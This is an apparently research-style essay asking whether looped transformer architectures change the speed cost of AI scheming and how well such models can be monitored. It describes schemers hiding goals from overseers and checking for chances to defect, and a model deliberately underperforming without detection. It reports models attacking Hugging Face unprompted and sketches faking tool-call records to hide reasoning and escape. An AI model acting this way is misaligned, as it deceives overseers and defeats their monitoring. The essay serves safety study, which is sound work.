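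Their design, called DRC, runs a stack of layers several times before each move and carries its state from one move to the next. The main version has three layers and runs them three times per move. It solved 99% of new levels after a billion training steps, compared with 96% for a large ResNet, an untied network with no memory between moves. Giving trained agents extra computation by making them wait at the start of a level improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

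Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's state at each square, the direction in which a box would next leave the square and the direction from which the agent would next enter it. The probes did far better with the network's state than with the board alone.

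The decoded plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several parts growing at once. In some levels, the agent began to plan an obvious route, found that it was blocked, and switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour more and more closely over the 15 extra passes.

In levels built with a short route and a long one, they also edited the network's state to make it plan the long route. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own path and 80.6% for a box's path. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

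In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their own DRC agent also performed better when made to wait. Six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, mainly because it stopped pushing the first box too early. The agent also took extra time without being made to. It often walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments outside them. Making it wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

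Penalizing each step penalizes average time, but training kept this extra thinking because it increased total reward. Finishing a level earned 10 points. A six-step circle loses 0.6 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The threshold is even lower if we count the steps that the agent wastes on a level it has made unsolvable. A speed penalty of this kind removes only the computation that doesn't help.

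Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent had plans but didn't search by comparing them. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit of waiting didn't track the number of positions that a standard search algorithm had to examine. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the network's weights to describe its planning in more detail. The network keeps many maps of the board, and a high value at a square on one of these maps means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Small filters extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing its last steps so that another route can grow. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible,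 both routes stayed active.

This is close to the loop of proposing candidates, evaluating them and keeping the best. The network stores the filters once and applies them at every square on every pass. It doesn't score complete plans one after another, so whether it searches depends on which definition above one accepts. An agent trained on 10 × 10 boards also solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers made the filters 1.4 times as strong.

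It is less clear how much of this depends on repeating layers. Guez and colleagues compared designs that apply nine layers per move. Nine separate layers learned more slowly than three layers run three times but ended slightly ahead on medium levels (94% against 91.5%). One layer run nine times did worse than three layers run three times. All of these networks carry their state between moves, so even the one with nine separate layers reuses its weights across moves. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, which carries no state between moves. It can't benefit from waiting, because it computes the same answer each time it is given the same board.

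Recurrence wasn't enough either. DRC's filters use the same weights at every square of the board. A recurrent network without such filters solved only 74% of levels, and Guez and colleagues saw no gain from waiting in such networks. For these puzzles, sharing weights across space may matter more than sharing them across passes.

### Looped transformers that learn gradient descent

Sokoban agents are not transformers, and nobody has proved that training leads them to plan. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, proved something of this kind for a very simple looped transformer. Each prompt contains examples of inputs x and outputs y = w·x, where the hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict the output for a new x. It can do so by running gradient descent on its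 own guess at w, with one step per pass:

new guess = old guess + A × average of (x × error on x)

The learned matrix A sets the size and direction of the step. If x is a single number, each pass multiplies the error in the guess by 1 − A × (average of x²). With A = 1 and an average of 1.2, each pass shrinks the error to a fifth of its size and flips its sign, so about 0.03% of the original error remains after five passes.

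Gatmiry and colleagues prove that if each prompt has enough examples, the best possible model with L passes performs exactly L such steps, with A close to the ideal value for the typical prompt. They also prove that training gets close to this solution for one standard distribution of inputs. In experiments, models trained with two or five passes kept improving when run for many more passes, even on inputs with different statistics.

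The proof assumes much of what one would want training to discover. It simplifies attention and fixes most of the weights in advance, so the model is already close to performing gradient descent and training only has to find the right step. Its upper limit on the best model's error also rises with the number of passes, so it can't explain why more passes help. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, later proved that looping does improve the result. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows for a closely related task that the error can shrink in proportion to e^(−T/2κ), where T is the number of passes and κ measures how uneven the examples are. If κ is 5, 50 passes reduce this factor to 0.7%.

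On ordinary test data, one layer looped L times reached roughly the same error as L separate layers. When the test data changed, the looped models in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) were more robust than untied models with the same number of layers, especially when the training tasks were least varied. This fits the idea that weight sharing limits how far layers can specialise.

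The shared step can differ from the textbook one. Ott (2025) found in *Context Collapse* that, in a two-pass model with two-dimensional inputs, weight sharing adds a rotation to the best step once a prompt has 15 or more examples.

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network that uses gradient descent to improve an internal guess counts as an optimiser. But in the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, its author wrote that a network that ran only about five such steps before acting wouldn't be very "search-like", since most of the work would lie in setting up the starting point and the error signal.

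### Searching for a solution and pursuing a goal

A Sokoban agent searches for a way to finish the current level, and the looped transformer searches for weights that fit the current prompt. Neither has shown a goal that extends beyond its task. A schemer would need such a goal, and would also have to know that it is in training and understand how its behaviour in training affects what it can do later.

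In their follow-up, Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe their agent as proof that trained agents can contain an optimiser with a learned objective. They also found that this objective differs from the training reward. The reward penalises every step, but the values that represent a path don't depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the two ends of the shorter route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. This difference between the learned objective and the training reward gives the agent no reason to hide anything, however.

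Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a model to have a coherent objective. Search also doesn't distinguish schemers from honest models, since all three of Shavit's toy programs contain it. Looping would therefore help schemers more than honest planners only if it reduced the resources schemers need for their extra round of planning, and none of these experiments gave a model a reason to plan about its own training.

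## How large is the speed cost of scheming in a looped model?

A schemer uses extra computation to plan but saves parameters by having a simpler goal. In the untied 1,000-layer model that Carlsmith imagined, the planning took 0.1% of the computation and the simpler goal saved 0.0001% of the parameters, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He invited readers who know other architectures to attempt a more rigorous version. The recalculation below is illustrative and is not Carlsmith's. It first changes only the architecture, then relaxes his assumptions one at a time.

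### One decision in ten passes

Carlsmith allows up to ten serial steps per layer, so a ten-step decision to do well in training takes about one layer's worth of time. The model he considers has a trillion parameters, or a billion per layer.

If a model instead has 100 of these layers and loops them ten times, it has the same effective depth and computation per token as the untied model but stores only 100 billion parameters. The decision still takes one of 1,000 layer applications, or 0.1% of the computation. The million parameters that a concept like honesty might need are now 0.001% of the total, so the ratio between the two percentages falls to 100.

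For an equal-parameter comparison, suppose instead that the model keeps all 1,000 layers and loops them ten times. The goal again takes 0.0001% of the parameters, but the decision now takes one of 10,000 layer applications, or 0.01%, so the ratio is again 100.

Both results assume that the model reaches its decision on one pass and does something else with that layer on the other nine. If the reasoning occupies its layer on all ten passes, it takes ten times as much computation and the ratio returns to 1,000.

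| Model | Reasoning runs on | Share of computation | Goal's share of parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 layers, run once | The only pass | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 100 layers, looped ten times | One pass | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| 100 layers, looped ten times | Every pass | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 layers, looped ten times | One pass | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
| 1,000 layers, looped ten times | Every pass | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

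The number of layers cancels out, which leaves:

ratio = 1,000 × (passes that include the reasoning / all passes)

Looping a block L times can therefore lower the ratio by at most a factor of L. On these figures, a model would need 1,000 passes to lower it to 1. If the simpler goal saves only 50 parameters, as in Carlsmith's pointer estimate, the ratio starts at 20 million, and ten passes still leave it at 2 million.

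The equal-compute result also assumes that a goal takes a million parameters in a model of any size, an assumption the equal-parameter result doesn't need. Carlsmith got that number by dividing 1% of a trillion parameters among 10,000 concepts. The same method gives 100,000 parameters per concept in the 100-billion-parameter model, and the ratio is then 1,000 even if the reasoning runs once. A fixed million makes sense if representing honesty takes the same amount of information in every model, but a smaller model might store a rougher version of the concept.

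### Whether the reasoning runs once or on every pass

Whether the figure is 100 or 1,000 depends on what the reasoning weights do on the other nine passes. A standard shared block applies all its weights on every pass. Suppose one layer contains a circuit that only works out that the model should do well in training. The circuit runs ten times whether or not the model needs the conclusion again, and the layer is never available for the task.

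Such a circuit would also take a lot of storage. A whole layer has a billion parameters, a thousand times as many as the simpler goal saves, so this schemer would need more parameters than an honest model and also run more slowly.

Hubinger's schemer avoids this because it plans about training with the same general search procedure it uses for everything else. The shared weights would run that procedure on training in one pass and on the task in the others, depending on the state that enters the block. The ratio of 100 requires a schemer of this kind.

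Studies of trained looped language models suggest that what a layer does changes little between passes. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight models from four families. They recorded where each attention head in the loop's last layer attends on each pass, then divided the change between passes by the typical difference between two heads. A score of 0 means that heads keep fixed roles, and a score of 1 means that they have no stable role. The eight models scored between 0.02 and 0.44. About half of the change was a drift shared by all heads. In Ouro, the rest of the change was almost the same on every prompt, so the heads were not changing roles in response to the prompt.

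*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar result for whole layers. In most of the models it covers, each layer settles into constant behaviour, and every pass goes through much the same stages as an ordinary model does from first layer to last. The repeating four-layer pattern that Kapl and colleagues found in their looped models is consistent with this.

However, a layer can keep its role while the content it works on changes. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow a path around a cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node a given number of links from the start. They used linear probes to find when each intermediate node became readable from the model's state. In a four-layer block that ran eight times, roughly one new node became readable per pass.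 With a lower learning rate, an untied 32-layer model also learned the task, but almost all of its intermediate nodes became readable only from layer 25 onwards.

The looped model used these intermediate results. When Sesodia and colleagues replaced its state between passes with the state from a prompt that had the same cycle but a different start, the model finished the other prompt's path. For this to happen every time, they had to make the swap after the second pass in two of three training runs and after the sixth pass in the third.

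So one set of weights can do the same kind of work on different contents in each pass. If deciding how to behave in training is the same kind of work as solving the task, a schemer could decide in one pass and then work on the task. If the decision needs specialised machinery, the fixed roles suggest that the machinery would run on every pass.

### How long a step takes

The cycle task also tests the assumption that ten steps of reasoning fit into one layer. The four-layer block took eight passes to follow eight links, or four layers per link. A two-layer block with 16 passes available usually finished in about 12, or three layers per link. If a step of instrumental reasoning takes as many layers as a link, a ten-step decision takes 30 to 40 layers. In a model with an effective depth of 1,000, that is 3% to 4% of the computation, and the one-pass ratio rises from 100 to between 3,000 and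 4,000.

This estimate may be too high, because looped models tend to use the time they have. In Sesodia and colleagues' untied model, three intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30, though earlier layers may have prepared for them. A model under more pressure to be fast might reason faster than the small looped models did.

### What a lost pass is worth

The ratio compares a percentage of computation with a percentage of parameters, as if losing 1% of either did equal harm. For looped models, the formula of Schwethelm and colleagues gives a rough way to convert between the two, because it has a block's contribution growing as the number of passes to the power 0.46. In a model that loops its whole stack, losing 1% of the passes is therefore about as bad as losing 0.46% of the parameters.

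The one-pass decision in the 100-layer model takes 0.1% of the computation, which is worth about 0.046% of the parameters. The goal saves 0.001% of the parameters, so the ratio is 46 instead of 100. In an untied model, losing a layer's work is the same as losing the layer, so the ratio stays at 1,000. Looping thus reduces the penalty for wasted steps, both because each step is a smaller share of the total computation relative to the stored parameters and because the computation it uses is worth less.

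Better loops would raise the speed cost again. With the extra channels between passes that increased the exponent to 0.65, the ratio would be 65. The exponent comes from models that had at most eight passes and kept four layers outside the loop, and it is based on how well they predicted text. Losing passes could hurt performance much more on a task that needs many steps in sequence.

### Reasoning alongside the task

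Carlsmith supposed that a schemer does no useful work until it has made its decision. If it can work while it decides, the speed penalty depends on how much of the layer its reasoning takes up. If the reasoning takes up 1% of a layer, the one-pass ratio falls from 100 to 1.

But two computations that run at the same time on the same token generally need different weights. One per cent of a layer is 10 million parameters, ten times as many as the simpler goal saves. The schemer would avoid taking extra time, but its description would be longer overall.

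It could avoid both by reasoning about training at a different token from the ones where it works on the problem. Any transformer, looped or not, could do this, for example at a comma.

Looped models seem to have spare passes for scheming on many tokens. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the top prediction after the first pass was already the final one for between 76% and 89% of the tokens in the models' answers. Later passes mostly made the model more confident in that token. In Huginn, only 33% of tokens had settled after one pass, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 passes to reach 90%.

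### Carrying a conclusion forward

A schemer that has decided to do well in training can save time by remembering the decision. It would have to keep the decision in the state between passes, and designs differ in how much they depend on the state. Huginn receives the prompt again on every pass, but Ouro receives it only at the start, so its state has to carry everything that later passes need.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested both types by adding random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. When the noise was four times as large as the state, models of Ouro's type produced broken text or fluent but unrelated text. Models of Huginn's type kept working with noise 50 times as large as the state, because they were trained to reach an answer from any starting point.

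This doesn't prevent a model like Huginn from remembering something it works out later. But Wang and Reid's experiments suggested that, on short prompts, Huginn carries information forward for only about two passes. A ten-pass schemer with the same limit would have to reach its decision about five times, which would make the ratio 500. The nodes in Sesodia and colleagues' models also faded about two passes after the path had moved on. Those models no longer needed the nodes, though, and training might preserve a conclusion that remained useful.

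Reusing the decision across tokens saves much more computation. Attention lets the model read, at later tokens, what it computed at earlier ones. If the model decides once and uses the result for 100 tokens, the computation per token spent on the decision falls by a factor of 100, ignoring the small amount needed to read the result. The looped model's ratio then falls from 100 to 1, and the untied model's from 1,000 to 10. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the ratios are 0.1 and 1. The length of an episode can therefore matter more than whether the model loops.

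A commenter on *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* suggested that a speed prior could still apply to one long episode if it measured thinking time per predicted word. A halting penalty in a language model does something close to this. It would still penalize the computation used to decide whether to scheme, but only at the token where the model makes that decision.

Activations normally disappear at the end of an episode. To keep the decision longer, the schemer has to store it in its weights, which adds to its description length, or in an external memory, which may not. Shavit recommended that developers avoid giving models memory that lasts between episodes, because a speed prior might have no effect on models with such memory.

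### Checking for a chance to defect

A schemer has to repeat some of its reasoning, because whether it could now escape or seize power depends on what it has just read. An untied model that runs this check at several depths needs a copy of the relevant weights at each one. A looped model needs only one copy, but each check still takes time.

If a check takes ten steps, as the decision does, then running both takes 0.2% of the computation in the 100-layer model when done once per token, and 2% when done on every pass. A schemer has little reason to check on every pass, because no new text arrives between passes. It could check once per token, after it has understood the input, or once per message.

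Carlsmith expects a reliable check to take more reasoning than the decision. A check of 100 steps would take 1% of the computation even if it ran on one pass, and would bring the ratio back to 1,000. He says that if a schemer checks too much, it neglects its task and training penalises it. If it is too cautious, developers have more time to improve their control over AI systems, and the schemer may be helping them. It could save effort by waiting for an opportunity so obvious that nobody could have faked it, but one might come too late or never.

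### Rare reasoning and adaptive depth

With adaptive depth, a schemer could use a cheap test most of the time and think at length only when something looked promising. Suppose every input takes 4 passes, and one input in 1,000 takes 12 more:

average = 4 + 12/1,000 = 4.012 passes, an increase of 0.3%

maximum = 4 + 12 = 16 passes, four times as many

A limit of eight passes would rule this out, but a penalty on average time would add very little to the loss for it. At PonderNet's settings, each extra pass adds about 0.003 bits to the loss, so the 12 passes add about 0.04 bits on the rare input but only 0.00004 bits when averaged over all inputs.

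Training does discourage wasted passes on the rare input, but that input comes up only once in 1,000. Training on hard problems may also counteract this pressure. Extra passes raise the reward on those problems, so if the model uses the same mechanism to add passes in both cases, training will tend to preserve it.

Long inputs may affect the developer's bill more than the penalty if every batch has to wait for its slowest input. With 64 inputs per batch, about 6% of batches contain at least one long input, and the average batch takes about 4.7 passes, an increase of 19%.

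Research on early stopping usually reports averages, which would hide such cases. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, the gate stopped the smaller Ouro model after an average of 2.65 to 3.94 of its four passes, depending on the benchmark. On one set of science questions, averaging 2.65 passes made the model about 1.5 times as fast as running all four, so the average was a good guide to running time, but not to what happens on one question in 1,000.

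Weight sharing may also make rare passes more capable. With halting like PonderNet's, the 12 extra passes would contribute to the training loss on only about one input in 1,000. Separate layers used this rarely would get little training, but a shared block is trained on every input. However, this training doesn't always carry over to additional passes. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro model for six passes instead of the four it was trained with, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a maths prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%.

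### Whether training would notice the difference

The shares in the table are all small enough that slack could make them irrelevant. In Schwethelm and colleagues' fit, the part of the loss that depends on model size is proportional to the effective number of parameters to the power −0.2. Reducing that number by 0.046%, the share used by the one-pass decision, increases this part of the loss by about 0.009%.

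If this part is 1 nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the decision adds 0.00009 nats to the loss and the simpler goal subtracts 0.000002. For comparison, the researchers estimated that using the same learning rate for all their designs raised each design's loss by less than 0.005 nats, an increase they accepted. That limit is more than 50 times what the decision adds. Even reasoning on all ten passes would add only about 0.0009 nats.

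Gradient descent can remove a small inefficiency if every batch pushes in the same direction, so training could still select against scheming despite these numbers. But they make it unlikely that anyone would notice the effect by comparing two models' losses.

Current looped models also still have much larger inefficiencies. With six passes available, Ouro's exit gate stopped on average 3.2 to 4.1 passes after the answer token had settled. LoopUS, a looped model made from an ordinary one, stopped 16.6 passes too late by the same measure. Some of those passes still improved the model's confidence, so not all were wasted. But the top prediction switched between passes about as often on harder maths problems as on easier ones, which suggests that these models were not short of passes. Ten steps of scheming reduce reward only on tokens where the task needs the last few passes, because on other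 tokens those passes are idle.

The result would be different if training left no time to spare, as in reinforcement learning on problems the model can barely finish within its limit. Losing a step to scheming could then turn a right answer into a wrong one. The penalty for scheming would depend on how often that happened, and the average share of computation scheming uses would be a poor guide to it.

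If training ignores both effects, Carlsmith falls back on the looser argument that many different goals would lead a model to scheme. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects that argument as well. Without that argument, a weak or absent speed cost would not be a reason to expect schemers.

### If goals are not separate parts

The comparison assumes that a network stores its goal in one place, where training could replace it with a simpler one and save parameters. If a goal instead consists of many learned habits, replacing it may not save a million parameters, but a schemer would still need time for its extra reasoning.

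A schemer might also perform worse because it doesn't value the task for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for a payment at the end, which he will spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to be the better bricklayer, because his tastes and rules of thumb are all about bricks. He considers the argument speculative for AI and gives it little weight. If it holds, a schemer's disadvantage is much larger than ten steps of reasoning.

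Looping could make goals easier to separate from the procedure that uses them. At equal compute, a looped model has fewer parameters for specialised habits, which favours a general procedure. In Sesodia and colleagues' experiment, the procedure was partly separate from the content it worked on, since the same weights produced a different destination when given a new state. If the separation were clean, a model given a state from a prompt with a different cycle would continue from the copied position along the links in its own prompt, but this happened in only one of five training runs. A position on a path is also much simpler than a goal, and nobody has shown that a looped language model keeps its goals in a replaceable part. If it doesn't, even a ratio of 1,000 may understate the speed cost of scheming relative to what it saves.

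## What have looped models shown about scheming itself?

The most direct test of these estimates would be to train looped and untied models in the same way and compare how often each hides a goal. No published study seems to have done this for deceptive behaviour, hidden goals or backdoors (bad behaviour that someone plants in a model and that a secret trigger sets off). Researchers have mostly measured how well people can oversee looped models, which is a separate question because a design could make schemers harder to catch without making them more common, or the reverse.

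### An experiment that would test it

Most of the models needed for such an experiment already exist. *Closing the Loop* compares a looped model with two untied ones trained on the same data, in the same stages and for the same number of tokens. The looped model and one of the untied models have 24 layers each. The other untied model has 72, which matches the looped model's inference compute at three passes. But the looped model makes four passes in training, so it uses about 1.4 times as much training compute as the 72-layer model. A 96-layer model would match its training compute more closely.

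To vary the number of loops, researchers could copy the equal-depth models of Schwethelm and colleagues. The models that run their middle block eight times store only about 31% as many parameters as untied models of the same width, so the experiment would also need a series of models with equal parameter counts. *Learning from Recurrence* has looped models that average 2, 4, 8 and 32 passes, plus a control without loops. But the two deeper models were trained with a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) from the two shallower ones, and with gradients computed only for the last eight passes. A test of scheming would have to keep such training details the same across models.

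The models would also need a goal that they can achieve only by concealing it. Suppose that in each episode the model gets an assignment, and an overseer asks what it wants. The model receives coins if it completes the assignment, but the episode ends at once if it tells the overseer that it wants coins. An honest model does the assignment because someone asked it to, and says so, but a schemer does it for the coins and works out that it should give the same answer. Both earn the same reward in training, but they behave differently in test episodes where the overseer has clearly gone and the model can take the coins directly.

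A model might take the coins in the test without having schemed, because it learned to seek coins during training. To measure this, researchers could run a second version in which the overseer doesn't object to models having coins as a goal. If looping produced more coin-seeking models in both versions, it would probably be affecting which goals models learn. If it did so only in the version where models had to hide the goal, a better explanation would be that looping makes planning easier.

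Researchers could train each looped design with no halting penalty, with a penalty on the average number of passes, and with a tight limit on the maximum number. If speed priors work against scheming, penalizing passes more heavily should make schemers rarer when the overseer asks its question in every episode. If the overseer asks in only one episode in 1,000, the penalty on average passes should make almost no difference, but the limit on maximum passes still could.

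Each design would need many runs, because small looped models that differ only in their random starting point often learn different things. Distinguishing a 20% scheming rate from a 40% one would take about 80 runs per design by the usual statistical standards. That many runs would be too expensive with large models, and small models may be unable to reason about their own training.

An easier experiment would be for researchers to plant the hidden behaviour themselves. They could train looped and untied models to misbehave on a trigger, give both the same safety training, and count how many still misbehave when triggered. This would show how well hidden behaviour survives safety training in each design, but not whether training would have produced it without the planting.

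Probing the models' internal states could help identify schemers, but only with good controls. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input could leak information about the reward. Probes scored perfectly on the model's state after every pass, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input alone. The probes may therefore have detected only that the input contained a leak, not what the model did with it.

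### Ouro's safety tests

Ouro's developers measured how its safety changes with the number of passes. They gave it 330 harmful requests from a standard collection, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Both sizes of Ouro became safer with more passes, even from five to eight, although training had used at most four. Among the versions that write out their reasoning, at four passes, the smaller model got the worst rating on 0.9% of requests (about three responses) and the larger on 0.3% (about one). Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an untied model from another company, also got the worst rating on 0.9%.

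Ouro's developers suggest that extra passes help it recognise harmful requests. In the smaller model, the internal states for harmful and harmless questions moved further apart with each pass. Answers may also seem less harmful because running a model for too many passes makes them less competent. The larger reasoning model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 76% at four passes to 39% at eight.

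These results are weak evidence about scheming, because a schemer that wants to look safe would also refuse harmful requests. The developers also did not test an untied model with the same training.

They also argue that looped models reason more faithfully, meaning that the intermediate steps determine the answer. They asked Ouro whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, and its answers after two and four passes agreed on only 36% of 1,000 pairs. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time, so the later passes clearly changed many of the answers. But this doesn't mean that a person could read the model's reasons from its state.

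### Opaque serial depth

Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. A policy researcher told Kahn (2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*) that chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

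An ordinary transformer can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing a token, so a long chain of reasoning has to go through text. A looped model can do more of that reasoning before it writes anything. Opaque serial depth measures this capacity as the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through something humans can read.

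Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define it using circuits:

depth of a computation = the minimum, over circuits of reasonable size that perform it, of the length of the longest path

opaque serial depth = the largest such depth between one readable point and the next

Each gate combines at most two numbers. Multiplying four inputs by their weights takes one level, adding the results takes two, and applying a simple function to the sum takes one more, for a depth of four. Without the size limit, a gigantic table of answers could make almost any computation count as shallow.

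Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. If a model can store unreadable activations in a memory that lasts between conversations, its depth has no fixed limit, because it can keep adding to earlier hidden reasoning.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives stricter rules for what counts as readable text. The model must have first learned the meanings of the text's tokens from human-readable material, and training must not send gradients back through those tokens. Developers can therefore calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training it. But a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish.

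Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, gives this approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers applied × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is how many numbers represent each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. With a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. Some examples with these dimensions:

| Model | Layers stored | Passes | Opaque serial depth |
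|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 120 | 1 | 10,320 |
| Looped, equal compute | 60 | 2 | 10,320 |
| Looped, equal parameters | 120 | 2 | 20,640 |
| Looped, more passes | 60 | 8 | 41,280 |

Looping multiplies a model's depth by the number of passes if the parameter count is held equal, but leaves depth unchanged if compute is held equal. Redwood found no openly available model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, so the last two rows would be outside the usual range. For models with adaptive depth, Redwood recommends tracking mainly the maximum depth used in practice.

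### Whether equal depth means equal concern

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an untied 64-layer model. It speculates that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights limits what it can compute. Wang and Reid found that Huginn carries information forward for only about two passes on short prompts, which suggests that looped models may not use all their nominal depth.

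This argument is about how much hidden reasoning a model can do. Training could still give different goals to two models with equal opaque depth, because weight sharing changes what a model has to store.

Even for monitoring, equal depth today doesn't guarantee equal depth later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that a developer may be able to release a model with few loops and later raise the number with little or no extra training. This isn't possible with an untied model. The post's author is therefore more worried about looped models in general, despite seeing no extra problem at equal depth. How far the number can be raised depends on the model. Huginn can use 64 passes, but Ouro gets worse beyond about four or five.

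Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets the threshold at 10,000 large serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without readable text in between. A 94-layer model performs about 470 per pass, so it would reach that threshold after about 21 passes. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks such limits are far too high. He says the circuit-complexity experts he asked think a depth limit is useful only if it is very low.

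A schemer may also need only a little hidden reasoning to find a way to do more of it. After the Hugging Face attack, the post on Astra concluded that a model doesn't have to plan a whole escape before it writes a token. It could first work out how to fake the record of a tool call (a request to run a program, for example), then use the faked record to hide further thinking. According to the post, twice GPT-4's depth probably wouldn't be enough for a robust plan of this kind, but 10 or 20 times might be.

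### What happens when Ouro runs for longer

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether extra passes make a chain of thought less informative. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In one condition, the prompt also told the model not to reveal that it had used the guess. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed that the guess had led to the first model's answer.

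The monitorability score adjusts for questions the model could have answered without the guess. If the model is right 80% of the time with the guess and 20% without it, at least 75% of its correct answers with the guess depend on it. If the monitor detects the guess's influence in 60% of those correct answers, the score is 60/75, or 80%.

For the smaller Ouro model, increasing the number of passes from four to eight lowered the score from 78% to 42% on logic puzzles, from 41% to 24% on science questions and from 54% to 44% on engineering questions. On the other five tasks, the score changed little or showed no consistent decline. Neither shorter chains of thought nor lower accuracy explained the pattern. In one logic puzzle, the researchers marked 22 references to the guess with four passes, six with six passes and none with eight, although the model still gave the suggested answer.

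These drops show a risk of running a finished model for more passes than it learned to use. Ouro learned to use at most four, so the drops don't show how a model trained with eight passes from the start would behave. And since the prompts told the model to conceal the guess, the experiment measured how well it hides something on request, not whether looping gives a model its own reason to hide things.

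Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six untied models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the guess, it scored 79% on average, while the untied models scored between 66% and 79%. This is weak evidence about looping because the models came from different companies and were trained differently, but it gives no sign that two passes make a model hard to monitor. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues, which reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary reasoning models in one setting.

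### Is GPT-6 Astra a looped model?

The question became more pressing at the start of September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth. According to the post on Astra's architecture, the article likened it to Huginn's design. Some experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

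OpenAI came close to confirming the report. Kahn writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible. But Pachocki described the limit as a depth about twice GPT-4's, which doesn't show whether any of OpenAI's models loops. He promised more details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out on 3 September, doesn't mention the architecture, and in October Wang and colleagues still described looping in Astra as speculation. The report concerned only Astra, so it isn't evidence about OpenAI's other models.

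OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it could avoid detection. Yet OpenAI found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

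If both findings are right, Astra misbehaves less often but is harder to catch when it does. The evidence of better alignment is uncertain, though, because Astra often recognises that it is being tested. The news site Transformer reports that the evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its tests of Astra much less informative.

The cause of the decline in monitorability is also unclear. Pachocki attributes the wider trend to reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Another possible explanation is that more capable models need to write down fewer steps.

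Even if Astra is looped, nobody can yet identify looping as the cause, because much else changed between the two models. OpenAI mentions alignment improvements to Astra, from the pre-training data mix to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. To test whether looping contributed, OpenAI would have to train an untied model of the same depth in the same way and see whether it was just as hard to monitor.

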